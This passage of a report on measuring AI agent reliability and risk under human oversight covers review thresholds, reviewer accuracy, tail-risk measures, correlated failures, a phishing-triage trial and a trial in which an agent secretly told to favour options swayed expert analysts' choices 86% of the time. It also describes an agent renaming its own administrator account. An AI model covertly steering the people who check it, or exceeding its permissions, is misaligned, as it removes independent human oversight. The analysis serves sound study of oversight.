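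These findings cover two benchmarks, each with one harness, and include no models later than mid-2026. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has already adopted the measures, but it keeps them separate and calls for evaluators to set a minimum for each before testing. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability (how well a system recovers from failures) and governability (how well people can control it). They also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person. Under that rule, an agent that hands over every hard case would have a very low error rate, so that rate means little without the share of cases handed over.

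### Choosing how much to review

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure, Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY), for deciding how much of an agent's work people need to check. Most of its developers work at the AI company Scale AI. They demonstrate it on 750 clinical audits. In each, an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage.

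The procedure starts with a definition of success, which in the main analysis is an answer that matches the reference answer. The evaluators then choose a set of possible oversight policies. Here, every policy accepts answers at or above some confidence threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. For each threshold, they calculate

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review

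They do this on half of the cases (375) and pick the cheapest policy that meets the target, which is the one with the fewest reviews if every review costs the same. A threshold that only just meets the target on these cases may do so by chance, so they require the threshold to beat the target by five percentage points.

The evaluators then freeze the policy and apply it to the other 375 cases. It qualifies only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for its reliability reaches the target. If it fails, they cannot adjust it and test it again on the same cases. Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen with the five-point margin qualified, compared with 46% of those chosen without it.

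Chatrath and colleagues ran 16 systems. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 working alone were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time, so a leaderboard would show them as tied. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. The difference came mainly from discrimination, which was 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Sonnet 5.

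The residual error formula makes the reason clearer. If each system was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, GPT-5.4's policy sent about 51% of its wrong answers and 35% of its right ones to review, while Sonnet 5's sent about 58% and 19%. Sonnet 5's policy therefore sent a larger share of its errors to clinicians and wasted less of their time on correct answers.

Other systems show why a single target, here 76%, can mislead. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2% with 10.9% of cases reviewed, but the lower end of its interval was 72.5%, so it failed to meet the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that worked sent every case to a clinician. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and had better discrimination, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3. Qwen's nearest usable threshold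 overshot the target by 11 points. Comparing systems across many targets is fairer.

The definition of success affects the amount of required review just as much. In about 22% of all runs, the agent's method of reaching its answer had a serious flaw, though the answer was sometimes correct. When Chatrath and colleagues counted these runs as failures, the required review rose to 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5, and two other Gemini systems needed a person to review everything.

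### What if the reviewers miss errors?

The clinical-audit study assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the cases sent to them right, but did not measure their accuracy. Under this assumption, no policy could achieve more than 90% reliability. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis with other assumptions, choosing a new threshold each time.

| Assumed accuracy after review | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
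|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |

With perfect reviewers, the two systems are almost the same. The large difference in the main result appears only when reviewers make mistakes, because an organisation then has to send them more cases to get the same benefit. At a target of 80%, most of the policies in the wider analysis sent every case to a person. No policy that let the agent decide any cases alone qualified at a target above 77.5%.

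An organisation that had already fixed its policy would want to know the lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet its target. For the policies chosen under the 90% assumption, Chatrath and colleagues put this break-even accuracy at 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5.

The same reviewer would probably not be equally accurate for both systems. By the same rough estimate as before, just over half of the answers that Sonnet 5 sent to review were wrong, compared with just over a third of GPT-5.4's. An agent that is better at flagging its own errors gives the reviewer a harder set of cases, because more of the answers in it are wrong. A clinician with the insurance reviewer's catch rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 5% would be right on about 76% of Sonnet 5's cases and 83% of GPT-5.4's. Neither is close to 90%, although both policies would still qualify. If she caught only half of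 the errors, she would be right on about 79% of GPT-5.4's cases, and that policy would no longer qualify.

This makes READY's break-even figure more useful than its headline figures. A hospital could insert errors into a few hundred audits, measure how its own clinicians perform, and compare the result with the break-even figure. The 90% figure gives the hospital no information about its own staff.

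### What approval and override rates hide

Many organisations already measure how often their reviewers accept the agent's decisions (the approval rate) and how often they change or reject them (the override rate). Neither rate shows how well the reviewers judge those decisions, because a careful reviewer working with an excellent agent and a careless reviewer working with a poor one could both approve 98% of them.

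The override rate can also be the same for a useful reviewer and a harmful one. The reviewer from the earlier example checks all 1,000 of the agent's claim decisions, 100 of which are wrong, and overrides 105 of them. Of those 105, 60 were wrong and 45 were right, so 85 errors remain. A colleague who overrides 105 decisions at random would correct about 10 wrong decisions and reverse about 95 right ones, leaving about 184 errors. Both reviewers have an override rate of 10.5%, which might reassure a manager because it is close to the agent's true error rate of 10%.

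*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. This is true over a long enough period, but if an agent is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer has a 61% chance of seeing no errors in her first 50 cases.

A high correction rate does not prove good oversight either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. It suggests combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases, the reasons for each rejection and the time reviewers spend. Measuring time helps because inattention can be the main problem. When *Counting the Bandages* led an AI reviewer to overrate the system whose drafts it checked, the reviewer let more errors through, entirely because it checked less. But time and activity are not enough by themselves. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were busy,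 and they were about equally confident on every task, but their success at finding defects varied widely.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers sometimes record their own judgement before they see the machine's, so that the organisation can measure how often they independently disagree with it. If a reviewer's judgement differs from the machine's in 12% of cases but she overrides only 2%, she is deferring to the machine in most disagreements. The organisation still needs seeded errors or a later recheck to find out whether she was right to defer.

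### When nobody knows the right answer

Measuring any of these error rates requires deciding which decisions were wrong, and people disagree about some of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by whether they were too risky to run automatically. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. A reviewer's measured catch rate could therefore change substantially depending on which colleague's labels are treated as correct.

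The deferral rate, which is the share of choices on which the person picks the option the agent favours, avoids this problem because nobody has to decide which option was better. On its own the rate is ambiguous, because the person might have chosen the same option without the agent. An experimenter can remove that ambiguity by randomising which option the agent recommends.

For example, managers might choose which of two applicants to interview, and 55% would pick the first on their own. The agent recommends the first applicant to half of the managers and the second to the other half. If the recommendations had no effect, 55% of the first group and 45% of the second would agree with the agent, for a deferral rate of 50%. If 80% of the first group and 70% of the second agree, the rate is 75%, and the recommendations caused the extra 25 points. The managers may have had good reason to follow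 the advice, but in a real company the agent would give them all the same recommendation, which would largely determine who got the interview.

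## Measuring risk

An error rate counts a misspelled name on an invoice and a payment to a fraudster as one error each, but a measure of risk has to distinguish them. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and how bad it would be. The risk is the whole list of possible events, called scenarios, with the probability and amount of damage an analyst assigns to each.

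A list of possible harms without their probabilities describes only hazards. An agent with the password to a customer database is a hazard, but the risk also depends on how likely the agent is to misuse the password and on safeguards such as backups and limited permissions.

No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a last line, with its own probability, for everything nobody thought of. They point out that the alternatives need this line too. A company that compares human approval with an automated reviewer must allow for unforeseen failures under both, although it usually has more experience with the old arrangement and so has less reason to expect surprises from it.

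### What the average hides

Analysts often reduce the list to one number, the expected loss, by multiplying each probability by the corresponding damage and adding the results. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* expresses this loss in units such as euros per year.

Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. Under policy A, 100 jobs in every 1,000 cause a $1,000 outage. Under policy B, only ten do, but one other job destroys data worth $90,000. Both policies have an expected loss of $100 per job.

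Kaplan and Garrick consider "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They prefer a risk curve, which shows, for every amount, the probability of losing at least that much. The first two rows of the table are points on that curve.

| Per job | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing $1,000 or more | 10% | 1.1% |
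| Chance of losing $90,000 or more | 0% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss | $100 | $100 |
| 95% Value at Risk | $1,000 | $0 |
| 95% Conditional Value at Risk | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 99% Conditional Value at Risk | $1,000 | $9,900 |

The last three rows are tail measures, which describe the worst cases. The 95% Value at Risk is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 95% of the time. Policy B looks perfectly safe by this measure, and would even if the lost data were worth $90 million.

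Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. For policy B, the worst 5% of 1,000 jobs are one that lost $90,000, ten that lost $1,000 each and 39 that lost nothing, so the average loss is $2,000. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defined CVaR as the average of the losses beyond the Value at Risk, assuming that losses vary smoothly. Applied to policy B, that definition would average only the 11 jobs that lost money and give about $9,100. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives the general definition, which always averages over the full 5%.

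They also warn that CVaR is only as accurate as the estimate of the tail. In 1,000 jobs under policy B, there is a 37% chance that the $90,000 loss never happens, and the company would put the 95% CVaR at around $200. If the loss happened twice, the figure would be around $3,800. This matters for agents because, as Pan and colleagues note, most agent failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. A company's own log is therefore unlikely to be long enough to estimate the tail, and the company will have to add scenarios it hasn't experienced.

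Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation that is qualifying an agent add a CVaR limit or a limit on the chance of a specified severe event. Either limit needs a realistic severity scale. Rabanser and colleagues' safety score weights the worst violation only four times as heavily as the mildest, so it can't represent the difference between a $1,000 outage and a $90,000 loss.

### Choosing the exposure

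Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could occur. Total harm can rise while harm per action falls, as in the software team's April figures. If a company's agents go from 50,000 actions a week to 200,000 while harmful actions fall from 2 per 10,000 to 1 per 10,000, the number of harmful actions doubles from 10 a week to 20. If the same number of agents work the same number of hours but faster, harm per agent-hour doubles too.

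The lower rate of harm per action may not mean that the agents are more careful. Suppose only actions that change something can do harm, and these rise from 10,000 to 16,000 a week while the rest of the growth in actions comes from reading files. Harmful events per 10,000 changes would then have risen from 10 to 12.5, and the rate per action would have fallen only because the agents read more files.

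Pan and colleagues suggest measuring agents' exposure in task-hours or tool calls, as carmakers measure it in miles. To show why exposure matters, they use data on 479 disengagements (times a self-driving test car left autonomous mode) from four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by number of disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Reports of agent incidents usually omit exposure, so they can show what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

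### When no harm has happened yet

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a record of zero complications does not mean zero risk. After n trials without harm, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of harm per trial is about 3/n when n is above 30. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it follows from the earlier formula for the number of clean checks.

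An agent with 3,000 clean runs could therefore still do harm in as many as one run in 1,000. At 10,000 runs a week, that would be ten harmful runs a week. A single harmful run among the 3,000 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

The "3" applies at the 95% confidence level. It becomes 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%, so a vendor could make the same clean record look more than four times as good by using 50% instead of 95%.

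The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. When a study reports no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. If the company's checks find only half of all harmful runs, the limit doubles to 6/n, or one in 500 after 3,000 apparently clean runs.

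An upper limit is a poor estimate of the actual rate. Suppose one agent has completed 300 runs without causing harm and another has caused harm 10 times in 30,000 runs. Treating the first agent's upper limit of one in 100 as its harm rate would make it seem 30 times as dangerous as the second, even though only the second has caused harm. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a similar paradox in drug safety, where the rule can make a side effect never observed in trials look more common than it is.

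*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a Bayesian estimate instead, which combines the clean record with a prior, a judgement made before the test about which rates are plausible. The prior should use real information, such as the record of similar agents. Two standard priors meant to express ignorance give average estimates of about one in 3,000 and one in 6,000 after the same 3,000 clean runs.

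### How many miles would it take?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, gives the classic illustration of the problem, using road deaths. It starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

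That is the easy case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating an improvement at the same confidence level, which would take the same fleet about 500 years. For a 5% improvement, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. Small reductions in the rate of a rare event are extremely hard to prove, even when they would save many lives.

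The human benchmark also changes over time. US traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A company comparing AI agents with people faces the same difficulty if its staff are also getting better tools.

Today's robotaxi fleets are much larger than 100 cars, and software agents can accumulate runs even faster. At 10,000 runs a day, a company would need 300 days to reach the 3 million clean runs that support a limit of one in a million. Establishing that each of those runs was harmless is harder than accumulating them.

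### When trials are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials are independent. Testers often break this assumption by running the same task repeatedly. Chatrath and colleagues treat repeated runs of one task as a single case and keep cases from the same patient, customer or site together in the analysis.

Suppose the 3,000 clean runs were ten attempts at each of 300 tasks. If the task completely determines whether the agent does harm, there were only 300 independent trials, and the limit is one in 100. If the task only partly determines it, a standard approximation for the number of independent trials is the number of runs divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of attempts per task and r is the correlation between attempts at the same task. With r at 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 545 independent trials, and the limit is roughly one in 180.

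Events in real use also cluster. In the California data, Pan and colleagues found that Waymo's monthly disengagements varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. In an analysis that ignored this extra variation, Waymo's rate per mile appeared to fall by around 2% a month. After they allowed for it, they could not distinguish the trend from no change.

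Pan and colleagues argue that evidence from one configuration may stop being valid when the model, instructions or tools change, so the count of clean runs may have to start again. Attackers cause a more serious failure of independence, because they look for an input that makes an agent misbehave and then use it repeatedly. Clean runs on ordinary work, however many, provide almost no evidence about how the agent will respond to that input.

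### Substitutes for counting harm

Because serious harm is rare, most evaluators count something more frequent. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is only 1.6 million clean miles, compared with 275 million for deaths. Bishop argued that seat belts and air bags would still stop most crashes from killing anyone, whoever was driving. In symbols:

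deaths per mile = crashes per mile × deaths per crash

A crash count measures how often crashes happen, not how often they cause harm, so it is a good substitute for measuring risk if the second rate stays the same. That is plausible for cars, though driverless cars could avoid mainly minor crashes, which would raise the rate. It is less plausible for agents, because the person who approves their actions is often the safeguard that keeps a mistake from causing harm. Changing the oversight policy may therefore change how often mistakes cause harm.

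**Near misses** are dangerous actions stopped before they cause harm. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous deletions a week, and a human reviewer stops 90 of them. With a new model and an automated reviewer, the agent attempts 50, and the reviewer stops 30. Near misses have fallen from 90 to 30, but harmful deletions have risen from 10 to 20. To use near misses as a substitute for counting harmful actions, the company would have to search a random sample of logs for all dangerous attempts, stopped or not, and show that the same share ends in harm under both setups.

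**Rule violations** are easier to count, but how well they measure risk depends on the rules. An agent might harmlessly break a rule by saving a file in the wrong folder, or follow every rule and still pay a forged invoice. Evaluators should check each rule separately by comparing harm in similar tasks with and without a violation. They should leave a rule out of the risk measure if the tasks with violations don't lead to more harm.

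**The share of irreversible actions** measures hazard rather than risk, because it leaves out how likely those actions are to be wrong. The share can also fall while the number of irreversible actions rises. For example, 1% of 50,000 actions is 500, but 0.5% of 200,000 is 1,000. The number of irreversible actions of each type is more useful, provided that past losses came mainly from the types being counted.

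The company should also test whether it can undo the actions it calls reversible. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to ask a coworker for a file location. It renamed its own administrator account to that coworker's name, sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for an answer. Resetting the agent would not have restored the account name. Resetting the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the study's 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

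**Time to detect and undo** predicts harm when damage grows with time, as it does in an outage or a data leak. It matters much less for a fraudulent transfer that nobody can recover after the first minute. A company can check whether the measure predicts harm by plotting the cost of past incidents against their duration, separately for each type of incident. It should record how long the repair took as well as how long detection took. In 31% of the runs Wang and colleagues studied, someone or something detected the agent's error, but no response removed it. This figure exaggerates the problem because the sample excludes successful runs, and a run that recovered would probably have succeeded.

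Risk scores from a model, such as those Anthropic assigns to its agents' tool calls, can cover millions of actions at low cost. But an average score is hard to interpret unless an action scored 8 is about twice as risky as one scored 4. Low scores also need checking, because most of the harmful actions can be among them. Suppose a model scores 1,000 of 100,000 actions as high-risk, and 5% of those are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the rest. The scores are informative, yet 99 of the 149 harmful actions are in the low-risk group. To validate the scores, people who cannot see them should judge a random sample of actions from every score level. The company should repeat this whenever it changes the agent or the policy.

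### Many copies, one mistake

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one agent, all with the same model and instructions, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. The average is one error a day, whether or not the copies fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of ten or more errors in a day is less than one in a million. If they always fail together, there are no errors on most days and 1,000 errors on about one day in 1,000. The average for the worst 1% of days is about four errors if the copies fail independently and 100 if they fail together.

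Many copies of an agent could fail at once because of a change in a tool they all use or a malicious instruction on a website they all visit. A long record of clean runs is only weak evidence against such mass failures, because the relevant number of trials is the number of times the shared conditions changed. After 20 updates without a mass failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is still about 14% per update, even if the agents completed millions of tasks in between.

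Correlated errors also weaken automated review. If two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If the reviewers are copies of one model and miss the same actions, the figure stays at 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying the agents' individual failure rates. An evaluator should instead give both reviewers the same seeded errors and count how many get past both.

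Companies can also limit the damage by updating a few copies first and capping the number of irreversible actions all copies together can take in an hour. To show whether this works, they would need to report the largest number of copies that failed from a single cause, along with the average failure rate.

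## Randomised experiments with people who supervise agents

Randomised experiments can measure the effect of an oversight policy. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for research, usually randomised, that measures how AI changes people's performance relative to the status quo. They write that such studies increasingly inform decisions about deployment, governance and safety.

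Uplift studies normally compare people who have AI with people who don't. Testing the claim that autonomy can rise while risk falls requires comparing two oversight policies for the same agent. A trial by a Microsoft economist comes close to doing this.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent in Microsoft's security software that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. Most of these emails are harmless. The agent labels each one malicious or harmless and gives a short explanation. In the product, it closes the emails it labels harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono calls this policy "resolve-benign".

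The trial used 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. Bono dropped 13 people who scored below 40%, leaving 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst judged 25 emails and was paid according to speed and accuracy. Recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

The analysts were randomly assigned to three groups. The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front of the queue. The blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had produced that order.

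The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono introduced errors by attaching wrong verdicts to some emails, with plausible explanations borrowed from other emails. In each queue of 25, the agent flagged four of the five malicious emails and one harmless one, so its precision and recall were both 80%. Bono says this is close to what Microsoft measures on large random samples. The perfect score on the original emails is consistent with that, because an agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 malicious emails about 9% of the time.

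### Where the 6.5-fold gain comes from

The paper's headline result is that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure after the trial, in which nobody used resolve-benign. The aware group judged all 25 emails, and Bono combined their answers on the flagged emails with the agent's own verdicts on the rest. The gain depends on how accurate the agent is and how many of the emails are malicious.

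| Share of emails that are malicious | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per minute, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times |

The figure of 6.5 is therefore for an agent that makes no mistakes. It falls to 5.0 with the accuracy that Microsoft measures and the share of malicious emails in the original sample, and to 3.1 in Bono's "pessimistic" case.

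Most of the gain comes from analysts reading fewer emails. When 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent reads more than seven harmless emails for every malicious one. Bono applied the same policy to the blind group's answers and estimated that leaving emails unread accounts for 83% of the 6.5-fold gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations for 17%.

The comparison that Bono did run, in which both groups read everything, shows a much smaller effect on speed. The aware group took an average of 50.5 minutes over the 25 emails and the control group 56.9. If the agent had no effect at all, chance would produce a difference at least this large 47% of the time. The aware group did spend its time differently, with about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email compared with 1.9 for controls. (Bono's table gives all these times in seconds per email, but the numbers fit together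 only as minutes, with the two larger ones covering the whole queue.)

### What analysts missed

Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had called harmless. Analysts who saw that verdict missed the email 46% of the time, compared with 17% for controls. They also recognised 86% of the harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly, compared with 65% for controls. In both cases they agreed with the agent more often. They had some reason to, since Bono had told them that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

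The two groups hardly differed on flagged emails. The aware group confirmed 88% of the malicious ones, compared with 82% for controls. In the aware group, 54% of analysts wrongly judged the harmless one malicious, compared with 48% of controls. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference in wrong judgements runs from roughly −13 to +25 points. A trial of this size could miss a good deal of rubber-stamping.

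Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a similar pattern in a study by researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute. In the study, 416 people checked an AI's answers, some with help from an AI assistant. Overall accuracy was 62.5% without help and 61.7% or 64.5% with it, depending on the assistant. However, people with help caught 20.6% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 36.7% for people without it. Overall accuracy changed little because help also made people more accurate when the AI was right.

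Paying people for accuracy reduces their errors, but not by enough to rely on. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and the AI advice was always wrong. When correct answers earned money and wrong ones cost money, people followed the advice less and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without AI. Bono's analysts also had money at stake, and nearly half of the aware group missed the seeded email.

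Bono's percentages are detailed enough to compare three policies on the same queue of 25 emails, five of them malicious. The trial measured the first two columns of numbers, and the last column is calculated.

| Average per 25 emails | Analyst alone | Analyst sees verdicts and reads everything | Agent closes "harmless" emails unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails read | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Malicious emails missed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
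| Harmless emails condemned | 7.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| All errors | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Total errors halve with each of the two steps towards autonomy, but the last step raises the number of missed attacks by more than half. A vendor could truthfully report that each step made decisions more accurate without mentioning this increase, even though missing an attack usually does far more harm than deleting a harmless email. When analysts saw the agent's verdicts but still read every email, they missed about as many attacks as they did without the verdicts, because their extra misses where the agent was wrong cancelled out their gains elsewhere.

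### How good the agent has to be

Suppose a company receives 1,000 reported emails, 120 of which are malicious. Analysts working alone have a recall of 0.79, the control group's average, so they miss about 25. Under resolve-benign, the team catches a malicious email only if the agent flags it and an analyst then confirms it, which aware analysts did 88% of the time. So:

team's recall = agent's recall × 0.88

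With an agent whose recall is 0.8, the team's recall is 0.70 and it misses about 36 malicious emails, 11 more than before. With a perfect agent, the team misses about 14. The two policies miss the same number when the agent's recall is 0.79/0.88, or about 0.90. Using the agent saves time either way, but it reduces missed attacks only if the agent's recall is above that value.

The break-even point is uncertain. The control group included more beginners, who were better at catching phishing. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates that a perfect agent would raise recall by 13 points instead of nine. That lowers the break-even point to about 86%, which is still above the 80% that Microsoft measures.

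With an 80% agent, recall fell by nine points in the raw averages and by four after the adjustment. Bono concludes that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs" because this loss was not statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real loss. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay close to that of manual work, such as within three points either way, and both estimates fall outside that range. Testing this properly would take a non-inferiority trial, which has to rule out any loss larger than a margin set in advance.

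The company could also spend some of the time it saves on rechecking closed emails. With precision and recall of 80%, the agent flags 120 emails and closes 880, of which 24 are malicious. To bring total misses back down to 25, analysts need to find about ten of those 24. If they recheck a random sample and can see the agent's verdicts, they catch 54% of the malicious emails in it and need to read about 700 emails. If the company hides the verdicts, they catch 83% and need to read only about 460. Including the 120 flagged emails, they then read fewer than 600 of the original 1,000 and miss no more attacks than before.

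That estimate is probably optimistic, because Bono's seeded errors were ordinary malicious emails with a false label and may have been easier to spot than natural errors. Analysts may also pay less attention when fewer than 3% of the emails they review are malicious, compared with 20% in the trial. The advantage of hiding the verdict is more likely to recur outside the trial than the exact numbers are, and a company could test for it cheaply with its own seeded emails.

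### Anthropic's trial of judgement calls

Bono could count errors because every phishing email had a right answer, but many decisions that experts make with agents have several defensible answers. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) starts from the usual assumption that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The underlying paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests that assumption in a randomised trial.

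Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what, spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. They estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to expand it or end it. On the way they had to make four choices, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces:

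- measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms directly with statistical adjustments, or compare how they changed over time
- assess the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled
- give every farm equal weight or weight farms by production

According to *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, each of these choices could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, and the cooperative needed a gain of only 3% to 4% to expand the programme.

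KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports an experiment in which a coin flip decided, for each analyst and each choice, which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and switch to the other option if the data clearly supported it.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence. The agent's support therefore made an analyst 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option. If nobody picked an option just to contradict the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent agreed with half of those choices by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

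Forming an opinion beforehand only partly protected analysts from being swayed by the agent. When the agent argued against the side they had taken, 60% switched, about 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77% of the choices, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The final recommendation is the decision that most organisations would ask a person to sign. The agent's direct influence on it was weaker, at 17 points, and the confidence interval included zero. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. If the result is right, the agent has largely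 determined the recommendation before a manager who reviews only that recommendation sees it.

The manager would not have spotted the problem from written justifications. When asked to explain their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated an argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. If an organisation asks reviewers for their reasons, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests, the reviewers may therefore repeat the agent's reasons.

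Both options were defensible every time, so none of this deferral counts as error. It still matters for risk, because a person who adopts the agent's view is no longer an independent check on it. Without hidden instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs, so analysts at many organisations could arrive at the same answer and appear to confirm one another.

The real influence of such an agent could be smaller than 72 points, because the researchers told this one to take a side. They also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it is more of a reason for caution about borderline results such as the 17 points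 for the final recommendation.

### Faster and fewer flaws, but for whom?

Another 11 analysts did the same task without AI. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report on another Chinese technology site, gives the comparison:

| | With the agent (50 people) | Without AI (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Analyses with serious flaws in method or code | 6% | 55% |

These percentages correspond to three of 50 analyses with the agent and six of 11 without it. The 95% confidence intervals are about 2% to 16% with the agent and 28% to 79% without, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

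Self-selection is a more plausible explanation. In their abstract, Herdagdelen and colleagues describe randomising which options the agent favoured, not who had an agent. 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference the agent caused.

The result is still plausible, because a good coding agent makes fewer slips than a hurried person. It also fits with the deferral result, since an agent can prevent coding mistakes while making the judgement calls itself, and a reviewer who looks only for mistakes would notice only the improvement. But not every study finds fewer flaws. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used one agent on the data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid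 solutions. The experts more often gave up some completeness to break the task into parts and check the agent's work. The participants chose how much to delegate, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with the 11 analysts.

### METR's developer trials

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomised tasks instead of people (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. Because every developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

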